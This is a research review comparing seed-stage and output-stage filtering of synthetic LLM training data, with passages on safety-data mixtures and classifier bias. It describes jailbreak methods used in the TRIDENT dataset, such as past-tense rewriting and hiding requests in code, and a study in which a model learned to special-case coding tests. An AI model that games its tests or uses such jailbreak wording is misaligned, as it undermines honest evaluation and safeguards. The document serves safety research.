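Magpie, a 2024 method from Xu and colleagues, could filter only outputs because it didn't start from a persona, topic or example task that a seed filter could check. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the user's request, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 chat models only the first marker, and the models wrote requests of the kind users send. A second call produced the response. Xu and colleagues generated 3 million examples with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter one.

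They suggest eight measures for selecting from these, including the difficulty of the request, its similarity to others and the reward of the response. They recommend using the reward to remove "low-quality responses, such as repetitions or refusals". Five of their six ready-made filters for the smaller dataset also keep only the longest responses. Refusals are usually short, so this rule probably removes some that passed the reward threshold. Two of the filters differ only in whether they apply the length rule. The one without it keeps 338,000 examples, and the other keeps the longest 300,000 of those.

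Filtering made the trained models more helpful by the usual measure, AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. After a correction for length, a Llama 3 model won 21.7% of comparisons when trained on 300,000 unfiltered examples and 25.1% when trained on 300,000 filtered ones.

The effect on safety is harder to work out because Xu and colleagues do not say how many refusals their filters removed. There may have been few to begin with, since Llama-Guard-2 put only 0.002% of the larger dataset under suicide and self-harm. In the team's own tests, the Magpie model, which was trained on filtered data, refused 80% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering a harmful request. Meta's Llama 3 chat model refused 93%. On plainly harmful requests, the figures were 80% and 85%. The Magpie model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, 52%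 against 54%.

### Magpie against Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues found a much larger gap. A model listed as Magpie 8B averaged 46.4 across their six safety tests, while Tülu 3 8B averaged 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning. The two models differ in too many other ways to tell whether the missing refusals caused the gap.

The most obvious difference is Tülu 3's safety data. Tülu 3 scored 74.7 without it, so that data accounts for 18 points of the 47-point gap between the two models. The other 28 could come from the rest of the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, or the training method.

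The models had probably also reached different stages of training. Magpie 8B scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Xu and colleagues report a similar score, 50.1, for a model trained on Magpie data with DPO, but only 25.1 for supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO reduced Tülu 3's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2, so a comparison at the same stage would show a somewhat smaller gap. Two other fine-tuned models of the same size, RLHFlow SFT V2 and MAmmoTH2, also had safety scores in the forties, at 43.5 and 47.8.

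A fair test would compare two models trained the same way, except that one is trained on the Magpie data with its refusals and the other on the data without them. Xu and colleagues came close by training models on raw and filtered versions of the data, but they compared the models only on helpfulness.

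## Which works better when the two are compared directly?

Published pipelines differ in their generators, classifiers and goals, so comparing one that filters seeds with one that filters outputs reveals little about which stage is better to filter. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, came much closer to a fair test. They applied the same filter, called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), to the seeds, to the generated prompts, to both and to neither. They aimed to make the model more helpful and measured only helpfulness.

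### How RIP scores a prompt

RIP judges a prompt by the responses it gets. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt x, usually 64, and a reward model scores each one. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response y_c for DPO and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected response y_r. RIP then computes three numbers:

- the reward of the rejected response, r(y_r|x)
- the length of the rejected response
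- the gap between the two rewards, r(y_c|x) − r(y_r|x)

A prompt stays in the data if the first two are high enough and the gap is small enough. The idea is that a vague or garbled prompt doesn't make clear what is wanted, so the model's responses vary widely and the worst is poor. A clear prompt should get a decent answer even on the worst of 64 attempts.

Yu and colleagues first tried this on 20,000 opening messages from WildChat, setting each threshold at the median. Of these messages, 4,538 (23%) passed all three tests.

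### Seeds, outputs, both or neither

Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct generated synthetic prompts from eight examples at a time, as in Self-Instruct. The examples came either from all 20,000 WildChat prompts or from the 4,538 that had passed RIP. Each pool yielded 20,000 synthetic prompts. The researchers then trained the same Llama model with DPO, either on all the synthetic prompts or only on those that passed RIP.

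| RIP applied to | Training prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20,000 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Seeds only | 20,000 | 53.6 | 56.1 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Generated prompts only | 16,261 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Both | 18,812 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries, and WildBench has 1,024 hard tasks from real conversations. Language models judge the answers on all three benchmarks, and higher scores are better.

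Yu and colleagues conclude that filtering outputs works better than filtering seed prompts, and that doing both works best. Their results support that ranking only on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score. On the other three measures, filtering seed prompts alone beats filtering outputs alone, and on Arena-Hard and WildBench it also beats doing both.

Answer length accounts for some of the disagreement. The seeds-only model wrote answers about 24% longer than the outputs-only model on AlpacaEval 2 and 39% longer on Arena-Hard, and model judges tend to favour long answers. The correction is meant to cancel that preference, which is a reason to trust the first column more. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence intervals of the three filtered models also overlap. The WildBench differences are hard to interpret because the paper gives the unfiltered model 40.0 in one table and 41.0 in others. Either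 filter seems to help, but four models and three conflicting benchmarks are not enough to show which helps more.

The gains from the two filters are also not additive. If they were, the model with both filters would have scored 62.8 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, 46.1 on Arena-Hard and 48.9 on WildBench. Some shortfall is expected, because a filter on outputs has less to remove when the seeds are already clean. That would explain a smaller gain, but not why the combination did worse on WildBench than either filter alone. This could be noise, or the two filters together may have narrowed the data too much.

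The comparison is imperfect because the training sets differ in size and the filters differ slightly. The size difference probably matters little, since enlarging the filtered WildChat set from 4,538 prompts to 20,000 raised the length-corrected score only from 57.8 to 58.5. As for the filters, seeds had to pass length, reward and gap tests, while the paper's settings list only the length and reward tests for generated prompts.

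### How much the seed filter left for the output filter

The set sizes show that 81% of prompts written from unfiltered seeds passed the later filter, compared with 94% of those written from filtered seeds. Filtering the seeds therefore cut the failure rate by about two-thirds, but 1,188 prompts written from filtered seeds still failed.

Llama wrote acceptable prompts four times out of five even when its examples were unfiltered. Only 34% of the original WildChat prompts passed the length and reward tests, so a typical set of eight unfiltered examples contained fewer than three that would pass. If something similar holds for harm, a cautious generator would write fewer harmful prompts than you would expect from its seeds, leaving fewer for a seed filter to prevent.

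Seed filtering also needed a large seed pool to work. With only 256 of the filtered prompts as seeds, the model trained with seed filtering alone scored 50.0 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, barely above the 49.1 with no filtering. Adding the output filter raised the score to 58.9. The output filter made up for most of the loss from the small pool, but it could not add topics that the generator never wrote about.

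Filtering seed prompts saved no money here. DPO needs responses to every generated prompt, so the output filter reused those responses. The seed filter needed 64 responses to each of 20,000 seeds, or 1.28 million in total, before the model wrote any new prompts. A developer could recover part of this cost by reusing the filtered pool.

A more basic limit is that RIP can score these seeds only because they are prompts. A model can't answer a persona, so the seeds-only results probably overstate how well persona filtering would work.

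### Judging prompts with and without their responses

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues ran RIP and seven other filters on the 20,000 human-written WildChat prompts and trained a model on what each filter kept. The comparison bears on how much a filter loses by using only the prompt.

| Filter | Text it uses | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
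| None | | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Model judge, useful or not | Prompt | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Model judge, 0 to 5 | Prompt | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Number of topic and intent tags | Prompt | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| Variety of tags | Prompt | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | Prompt and chosen response | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
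| Perplexity of the response | Prompt and chosen response | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| Word overlap | Both responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | Both responses | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

All four prompt-only filters lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score and raised the Arena-Hard and WildBench scores. RIP scored highest on all three benchmarks, but most of its advantage is again on AlpacaEval 2. It beat the yes-or-no judge, which kept slightly fewer prompts, by 1.1 points on Arena-Hard, and the other judge by 0.4 on WildBench. Access to a response does not guarantee a better filter, since the difficulty measure uses one and produced the worst Arena-Hard score in the table.

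RIP outperformed a prompt-only judge on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 prompts with human-rated response pairs. Models trained on the prompts RIP kept scored 34.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.8 and 29.5 for the judge, with training sets of similar size. The best version of RIP on this dataset filtered only by the length of the rejected response, so it is hard to say how much of its success comes from finding clear prompts and how much from finding prompts that call for long answers.

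### The prompts that GPT-4 declined

RIP does not test prompts for harm, but it removed nearly all the prompts a safety filter would remove. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each WildChat prompt three times, and counted a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 refused at least once for safety reasons. By that measure, 12.27% of the unfiltered prompts (about 2,450) were unsafe, compared with 0.00% after RIP.

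This happens because refusals are short and the reward model scores them low, so a prompt that leads to a refusal tends to fail both the length test and the reward test. The length test alone reduced the unsafe share to 0.02% and the reward test alone reduced it to 0.04%, while the gap test left it at 8.07%.

Because RIP looks at the worst of 64 responses, a single refusal can be enough. If the model refuses a prompt with probability r each time, the chance of at least one refusal is

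1 − (1 − r)^64

which is 47% for a prompt that the model refuses one time in a hundred and 96% for one that it refuses one time in twenty. If every refusal fails the length test, RIP can therefore remove borderline prompts that the model nearly always answers. Some of the prompts it did remove were plainly harmless. One group of 466 consisted mostly of requests for comic stories about fictional characters, including one about Shrek's flatulence, which Llama was reluctant to write in any detail. Another 646 asked for very short replies to chat messages, and short replies were what they got.

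Yu and colleagues ran no safety evaluation. They suggest that filtering out unsafe prompts could make the model safer, but filtering could also make the model less safe if it learns to refuse from seeing harmful requests paired with refusals. They also don't report what share of the generated prompts was unsafe, so it is unclear whether removing harmful requests from the seeds leads to fewer of them in the output.

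### Later experiments on helpfulness and reasoning

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team at Meta, extended the method by having the generator analyse two example prompts and write a plan before writing a new prompt. For general instructions, the seeds were 4,000 WildChat prompts that had already passed RIP, so the experiment varies only the filter after generation. It does fix the problem of unequal training set sizes, because the team generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples, kept the one whose worst response scored highest, and trained every model on 5,000 preference pairs.

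Filtering raised the average score across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each with two judges, from 53.9 to 54.7 with planning and from 47.4 to 49.1 with ordinary Self-Instruct. With planning, filtering lowered the Arena-Hard score under both judges but raised the AlpacaEval 2 score. The same pattern appeared in the RIP experiment when an output filter was added to a seed filter. Without any filter, planning raised the average by 6.5 points, so a developer with limited time might do better to improve the instruction to the generator.

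A single threshold for the whole dataset had shifted the mix of topics because reward scores are higher for some topics than for others, so Yu and colleagues chose the best prompt within each group of 32. The original RIP experiment used a single threshold, so part of its output filter's effect may come from a change in the mix of topics.

The gains were larger on maths and science questions, where a filter can compare answers, a firmer check than reward and one that a safety filter lacks. The generator wrote each problem together with an answer, and the team discarded the problem if that answer differed from the majority answer in fresh attempts. With 893 problems in each training set, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 54.2%.

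Work on seed selection without an output filter supports the same conclusion as the RIP pass rates. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) chose the seed questions on which a small model was least certain and had a larger model write new questions from them. Training with randomly chosen seeds took 33% to 100% more data to reach the same accuracy on maths and logic. An individual seed's score barely predicted the score of the question generated from it, but the median score of a batch of seeds strongly predicted the median of the resulting batch. If harm carries over from seeds to generated prompts as difficulty does, a seed filter can lower the average rate of harmful prompts without predicting whether a particular prompt will be harmful.

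The more recent *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the filter with a loop. A model reads a computer science paper and writes exam-style questions, with feedback after each failure, until one is hard for a weak model and manageable for a strong one. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. The paper compares training on 1,300 of these questions with training on 1,300 that a model wrote in a single pass, after the same quality check on both sets. The looped questions led to higher scores on both held-out tests, 0.774 against 0.727 on the easier and 0.632 against 0.500 on the harder. But the loop found an acceptable question for only about 2,800 of more than 10,000 papers, so this method also loses most of its seeds. An earlier Meta post, also titled *Autodata*, lists safety among the kinds of data the method might eventually produce.

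### Two near misses on safety

No experiment that crosses seed and output filtering and then measures safety has come to light. Two studies come near it from different sides.

*GR-SAP* (2026) describes a method for keeping a model safe while a developer fine-tunes it for something else. It generates harmful requests and responses to them, filters the requests for quality and relevance, and uses a guard model to find unsafe responses. Rewriting those responses gave a safer model than deleting the examples. Both options act on outputs, so this comparison doesn't test seed filtering. However, it does mean that output filtering could look better or worse in a comparison depending on what happens to a prompt whose response fails.

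The other study suggests that an output filter can miss effects of the generator's instructions. In the LessWrong post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even by writing special cases for them, which it did 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them with a model judge and by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on them without the system prompt. The model then cheated more on new problems than it had before training. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, cheating fell.

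The filter had checked the final code, but half of the responses mentioned the tests in the reasoning before the code, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Filtering the reasoning might have removed much of the effect. The dataset was also small, at 146 examples, and the same training reduced cheating in two models that already cheated often. Still, a hostile persona could plausibly leave similar traces in responses that a guard model passes as safe, and removing the persona beforehand would avoid them. Nobody seems to have tested this with personas.

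### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would keep RIP's four-way design but replace the quality filter with a safety filter. The seeds should be unscreened personas and the generator's instruction should be open-ended, so that the seed filter has something to remove. Both filters should apply the same written policy, even if personas and prompts need different classifiers. The output filter should have at least two versions, one that deletes the whole example and one that keeps the prompt and replaces the response, because *GR-SAP* found that this choice matters.

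Every model should train on the same number of examples, with newly generated ones replacing those each filter removes. Training another model on data with examples removed at random and replaced in the same way would show whether any effect came from which examples the filter removed. Researchers should publish the number of harmful and borderline prompts in each training set, and report each model's attack success rate and over-refusal rate together.

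The test sets would have to be larger than usual. With 200 harmful requests and an attack success rate near 15%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so a gap of five points could easily be chance. With 2,000 requests, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points. The comparison would also require several training runs per condition, because fine-tuning the same model twice can give different results.

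A first experiment that would take less compute is to retrain the four RIP models, which have only 8 billion parameters and at most 20,000 training prompts each, and run existing safety tests on them. The results would concern a quality filter that happens to remove harmful requests, but they would be the first to show whether applying the filter to seed prompts or to outputs makes any difference to safety.

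## How much coverage does seed filtering remove, and how is it measured?

Nobody seems to have published coverage figures for a dataset before and after seed filtering. A developer can still estimate the loss with standard measures of how varied a dataset is. Studies also show how much variety personas add and whose text safety classifiers wrongly flag.

### Three ways to measure coverage

The most direct method is to sort the examples into a taxonomy, such as a grid of topics and intents, and count the cells that contain anything. This treats a cell with one example the same as a cell with a thousand, so researchers also measure how evenly the examples are spread. If p_i is the share of examples in cell i, the entropy is

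H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

and 2^H is the effective number of cells, meaning the number of equally full cells that would give the same entropy. A dataset spread evenly over 100 cells has an effective number of 100. If 90% of it sits in one cell and the rest is spread evenly over the other 99, the effective number is about 2. A taxonomy can't show gaps that its designers didn't think of, or gaps inside a cell. A cell for self-harm looks full even if every prompt in it comes from a worried parent and none from a teenager.

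The second method measures how widely the texts vary in meaning, without needing a taxonomy. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the spread is the average distance between pairs of texts. Deleting a small topic barely changes this average, because a topic that makes up 0.1% of the examples appears in only about 0.2% of the pairs. Embeddings may also place two requests about picking locks close together even if one comes from a burglar and the other from a locksmith's apprentice.

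Self-BLEU measures how varied a dataset's wording is, but it can't detect that two differently worded prompts ask for the same thing. It compares each example with the rest of the dataset using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, and averages the results. A lower score means more varied wording. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared its own set of harmful prompts with six older ones. Its set and HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers wrote, both scored 0.04 on Self-BLEU. But across 100 categories of malicious intent, its set had an entropy of 6.21 and HH-RLHF had 5.51, which correspond to effective numbers of 74 and 46 categories.

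### How a small filter can remove most of a topic

Let G(t|z) be the share of seed z's prompts that fall under topic t. If a filter rejects a set of seeds R, the fraction of topic t that disappears is

L(t) = Σ_{z∈R} Q(z) G(t|z) / Σ_z Q(z) G(t|z)

A seed filter can remove a far larger share of a topic than the share of seeds it rejects. Suppose 200 of 100,000 personas are former prisoners, and each persona yields ten prompts. Finding work or housing after prison is the subject of 30% of the former prisoners' prompts and 0.02% of everyone else's. The former prisoners then account for 600 of the roughly 800 prompts on the topic, so a filter that rejects them removes 0.2% of the personas and 75% of the topic. The topic's taxonomy cell still contains about 200 prompts, and the average embedding distance and Self-BLEU would barely change. To find the loss, the developer would have to compare the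 number of prompts on that topic before and after filtering.

### Safer-Instruct and the shrinking share of self-harm

Few papers publish such counts, but Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) do in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, an early pipeline that built safety preference data backwards from existing texts. They trained a LLaMA model to write the prompt that would have led to a given text, then gave it hate speech, erotic stories, and posts about illegal schemes and self-harm. Each source text became the rejected response to its prompt. The pipeline kept only the prompts that GPT-4 judged *unsafe* to answer, since the aim was to teach refusal. GPT-4 also wrote the preferred responses and checked them, so the yields below reflect both the prompt filter and the response check.

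| Topic | Prompts before | Prompts kept | Yield | Share before | Share after | Share among rejected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5,004 | 3,274 | 65% | 23% | 32% | 14% |
| Sexual content | 4,411 | 2,149 | 49% | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Illegal activities | 4,198 | 2,384 | 57% | 19% | 23% | 15% |
| Self-harm | 8,604 | 2,447 | 28% | 39% | 24% | 51% |

Self-harm went from the largest topic by far to about a quarter of the data. Shi and colleagues don't explain its low yield, but some of the source posts came from Reddit forums on depression and suicide. A prompt based on a post by someone in distress may well be safe to answer and important to answer well.

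The last column shows roughly what an ordinary safety filter would have done with the same judgments. It would have kept the prompts that this pipeline discarded, and self-harm would have grown to about half the data. Either seed filter multiplies a topic's share by the ratio of that topic's pass rate to the average pass rate, as a filter on responses does.

Filtering removed 72% of the self-harm prompts, but the effective number of topics rose slightly, from 3.8 to 3.9, because self-harm had dominated the set. A developer who looked only at entropy would have concluded that coverage improved.

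Filtering can remove the most examples from a topic that isn't obviously dangerous. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.32% of a million synthetic examples, and 3.60 of those 4.32 percentage points were "specialized advice". According to the paper, such examples call for care from the reader rather than being directly harmful, but flagged content will be removed before release, so about five-sixths of the deletions would be specialized advice.

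### Steering the generator towards the gaps

A developer who finds a gap can ask the generator to fill it. *DATA ADVISOR* (2024) argues for doing this during generation, because filtering afterwards can discard most of a dataset. It cites earlier work that judged 83% of one popular instruction set harmful to training.

The method adds three steps to the Self-Instruct loop. An advisor model keeps a running summary of the safety issues in the data and updates it with each new example. The advisor then identifies one issue that is missing or rare, such as cyberbullying. The generator receives that issue with a few example prompts and writes a new prompt that covers it.

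In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote 10,000 prompts with the advisor and 10,000 with plain Self-Instruct, and a safety-trained Llama 2 model answered both sets. The researchers added 9,000 general instructions to each set and trained three base models on each. On CatQA, a test of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 51.6 points with the advisor and 41.5 without it. On a second test, the gains were 31.3 and 26.7 points. The advisor's advantage was largest for economic harm on CatQA (24 points) and for organised crime and terrorism on the second test (28 points). General knowledge scores were also 1.6 points higher with the advisor.

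The comparison with Self-Instruct is the best evidence for the advisor, though the two pipelines also differed in how many examples they gave the generator. The published ablation tested the training mix rather than the advisor. Without the safety data, the Mistral model's safety score on CatQA fell by 51.5%. Without the general instructions, its safety score exceeded 99%, but its knowledge score dropped below that of the untrained base model.

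An advisor can only request topics that it can name and that the generator will write about. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) works with single prompts. When a model fails to produce a usable training response to one, the pipeline repairs the example instead of silently dropping the prompt.

*TRIDENT* uses personas to broaden coverage. An uncensored Llama model writes a scenario for each of 14 kinds of harm and infers a persona from it, such as a charismatic hacker who manipulates others. The model then invents related personas and writes harmful requests as each one. The pipeline keeps only the requests that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe and uses a BLEU threshold to remove near-copies, which leaves 26,311 examples. A second set of 18,773 examples disguises the requests with one of six jailbreak methods, such as rewriting them in the past tense or hiding them in code. A seed filter would defeat the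 purpose of this pipeline because many of its personas are criminals by design.

### Whether wider coverage makes a model safer

Wu and colleagues tested each kind of variety separately by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on narrower versions of their data. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o-mini gave the answer the worst harm score, so their attack success rates are lower than if they had counted every answer that complied.

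Two fine-tuning sets were designed to have less varied wording. One contained requests rewritten in simpler vocabulary, and the other contained the 3,000 most similar requests. Averaged over seven tests, the attack success rate was 27% before fine-tuning, 19% after fine-tuning on either of these sets, and 12% after fine-tuning on 3,000 requests from the full set. The selected requests probably also covered fewer topics, so wording may not explain the whole difference between 19% and 12%.

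An experiment on intent compared training on two of the 14 kinds of harm with training on all 14. Both made the model safer across all the kinds of harm. Training on only two gave slightly better results on those two and worse results on the others, so safety training carries over only partly to topics missing from the data.

The results for jailbreak methods were clearer. The average attack success rate fell from 37% to 24% after training on past-tense requests alone, to 20% with another single method, and to 10% with the mixture. Past-tense training cut attack success from 41% to 12% on a past-tense test, but success rose from 44% to 49% on a role-play test.

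Across datasets, however, coverage scores predict safety poorly. The table shows the diversity score of each of the six older datasets and the average attack success rate after training on up to 3,000 of its examples.

| Dataset | Self-BLEU | Effective number of intents | Source of responses | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBreak | 0.05 | 45 | Written with TRIDENT's template | 10% |
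| AART | 0.13 | 37 | Written with TRIDENT's template | 12% |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 34 | Written with TRIDENT's template | 13% |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 47 | Written with TRIDENT's template | 17% |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.06 | 38 | Original | 19% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.04 | 46 | Original | 32% |

The two datasets that kept their original responses did worst, so response quality probably mattered a lot. Among the four whose responses came from the same template, WildChat had the widest range of intents and the most varied wording, but training on it produced the least safe model. A seed filter that removes a little coverage might therefore have no visible effect on safety, unless it removes an entire type of attack or harm.

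### How much variety personas add

If personas add little variety, removing some of them can't reduce coverage much. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared the instruction-following prompts from Persona Hub and Tülu 3 with two human-written sets. The persona-made prompts were more repetitive on all five measures. One measure was how much a compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text compresses more. The persona sets shrank by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, and the human sets by 2.58 and 2.47. The comparison did not include a matching set generated without personas, which might have been even more repetitive.

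They did make that comparison for responses. Two large models answered 100 creative-writing prompts, first without a persona and then with each of 100 personas. For Llama 3.3 70B, the personas lowered the compression factor from 2.77 to 2.71. Telling the model to keep to the length of a human answer, with no persona, lowered it to 2.57. Personas helped DeepSeek-V3 somewhat more, lowering the factor from 2.36 to 2.27, about the same as the length limit did.

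Kambhatla and colleagues also cut each persona down to its first clause, so that "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". The factors were then 2.71 and 2.30, almost as good as with the full descriptions. This suggests that a filter can remove one PR manager from a large collection with little loss if others remain, but that removing every member of an occupation would be a significant loss. However, the measures mostly concern wording, and the personas were used to answer prompts rather than write them.

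Opinions can converge even when descriptions look varied. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models. Some contained only census attributes such as age, sex, race and state, while others had progressively more detail written by a model. As the model wrote more, the descriptions became more positive and the personas' simulated opinions drifted further from real surveys and election results. With freely written descriptions, simulations using one Llama model predicted that Democrats would win every US state in 2024.

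A safety filter that deletes 1% of such a collection could narrow its range of views more than deleting 1% at random, which would hardly change it, because the hostile or unusual personas the filter flags may hold many of the rarer views. The loss would be greater in a collection built to include extreme people, as in *Persona Generators*.

### Whose speech classifiers flag wrongly

Filtering also removes more text from some groups of people than from others. Early evidence comes from web text for pretraining. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large web dataset whose makers had dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. Only 31% of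 the removed documents belonged to largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, law and same-sex marriage.

Classifiers had similar faults. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models on C4 after removing text with high toxicity scores. The models became less toxic but also worse at modelling text by and about marginalised groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues traced such damage to toxicity datasets in which harmless features of a group's language coincide with abuse.

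Newer systems still have this problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged replies that opposed hate speech but missed hateful statements that avoided slurs and group names.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested three guard models on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard the rates were 68.3% and 43.6%, counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. All three models also flagged women more often than men. These rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary text, because every sentence had already triggered at least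 one older filter. In a smaller sample, two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guards flagged, but they were judging whether to remove text from pretraining, not whether it violated a safety policy.

This audit is relevant to seed filtering because a persona is usually one sentence about a kind of person. If the same rates applied to personas, filtering with Llama Guard 3 would reduce the number of transgender personas relative to cisgender ones by 21%, and filtering with Qwen3Guard would reduce it by 44%. The true gap for personas is unknown.

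Dialect is more of a risk when filtering prompts or human-written seeds than when filtering personas, which models normally write in standard English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 image requests into five English dialects. One open classifier wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Random typos of matched severity did not account for the increase. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful requests, with a detection rate 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English than in standard American English. Depending on the classifier, filtering would therefore remove more of the harmless requests in a dialect or let through more of the harmful ones.

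Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran guard models on 300 posts containing slurs. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy to permit reclaimed language made its labels more accurate, but mainly by lowering its harm scores for both reclaimed and hateful uses. Chance (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that members of the same community can disagree about a post, so there isn't always a correct label.

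Retraining can fix some of this bias. Kim and colleagues removed the dialect gap in the open classifier by retraining it on equal amounts of each dialect. A developer who can't retrain a filter can still measure its bias before using it on seeds. They can run it on pairs of personas that differ in one detail, such as "a retired nurse" and "a retired transgender nurse", and compare how often it rejects each.

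## Do models need harmful requests in training to behave safely?

A perfect filter on seeds or prompts would leave a dataset with no harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on that dataset would be safer.

One side argues that a model learns to decline a request for poison only if its training data pairs such requests with good answers. A similar argument about pretraining is that a model that has never read hateful or dangerous text may be worse at recognising it later.

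The other side argues for keeping harmful material out of training data, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. Later safety training may only hide what a model learned earlier, and someone may find a way to bring it back. Including harmful requests also adds risk, because each one needs a good answer and an unreliable generator will sometimes write a bad one.

### How much safety data is enough

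*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) tested the first argument directly. The researchers pretrained 3-billion-parameter models in five ways, then gave them all the same post-training on 300,000 single-turn conversations. The general prompts came from WildChat, and the safety prompts came from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which Tülu 3 also used. Normally, 10% of the prompts concerned safety. The researchers repeated the post-training with safety fractions of 0%, 5%, 30% and 60%, adjusting the number of general prompts to keep the total the same.

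The evaluation measured attack success on eight benchmarks. Some contain plainly stated harmful requests, some wrap the requests in role-play or persuasion, and some use another model to reword them repeatedly. On most of the benchmarks, an attack counted as successful if any of five sampled answers was harmful, so the success rates are higher than they would be with only one answer.

Attack success fell sharply once the mixture included safety examples, but raising their share from 5% (15,000 examples) to 60% (180,000) reduced it only modestly further. Safety answers were also shorter than general ones, so they made up only about 3% of the text that the model learned to write in the 5% mixture, judging by the token counts that Minder and colleagues report.

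These results don't establish 5% as a general threshold. Minder and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 5%, so 1% might have been enough. They also kept the total at 300,000 examples, so their results can't separate the effect of the share of safety examples from the effect of their number. A developer with 2 million examples might need 100,000 safety examples to keep the share at 5%, or the 15,000 used in the study might be enough. Harmful requests made up a smaller share than the safety fraction suggests, because the safety sets include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

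The 0% mixture is close to what a thorough prompt filter would leave. Even its general prompts came only from WildChat conversations with a non-toxic first message, although a politely worded dangerous request could have passed that check. RIP removes nearly all unsafe prompts, so it would leave a similar set. Magpie 8B's low safety score fits the same pattern, though it may have other causes.

Adding safety examples had little effect on two other tests. One has 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which follows the researchers' written principles, or "constitution". The other presents dilemmas in which some options involve deception, power-seeking or other misconduct by an AI. Examples of harmful requests teach a model how to respond to such requests, but apparently teach it much less about what to do when a task is harmless and deception would help finish it.

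The answers mattered as well as the prompts. Minder and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, write a new answer to every prompt with the constitution in its instructions. They also gave it a label for the kind of harm in each prompt, so that jailbreaks in the data wouldn't work on it. For comparison, they trained on the same prompts, 10% of which were safety prompts, with the original answers from the source datasets. In 1.7-billion-parameter versions of the five models, average attack success was 14% to 19% with the new answers and 35% to 44% with the original ones. The researchers also replaced the answers to general prompts, so the gap may not come entirely from better answers to harmful requests.

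### How harmless training undoes refusals

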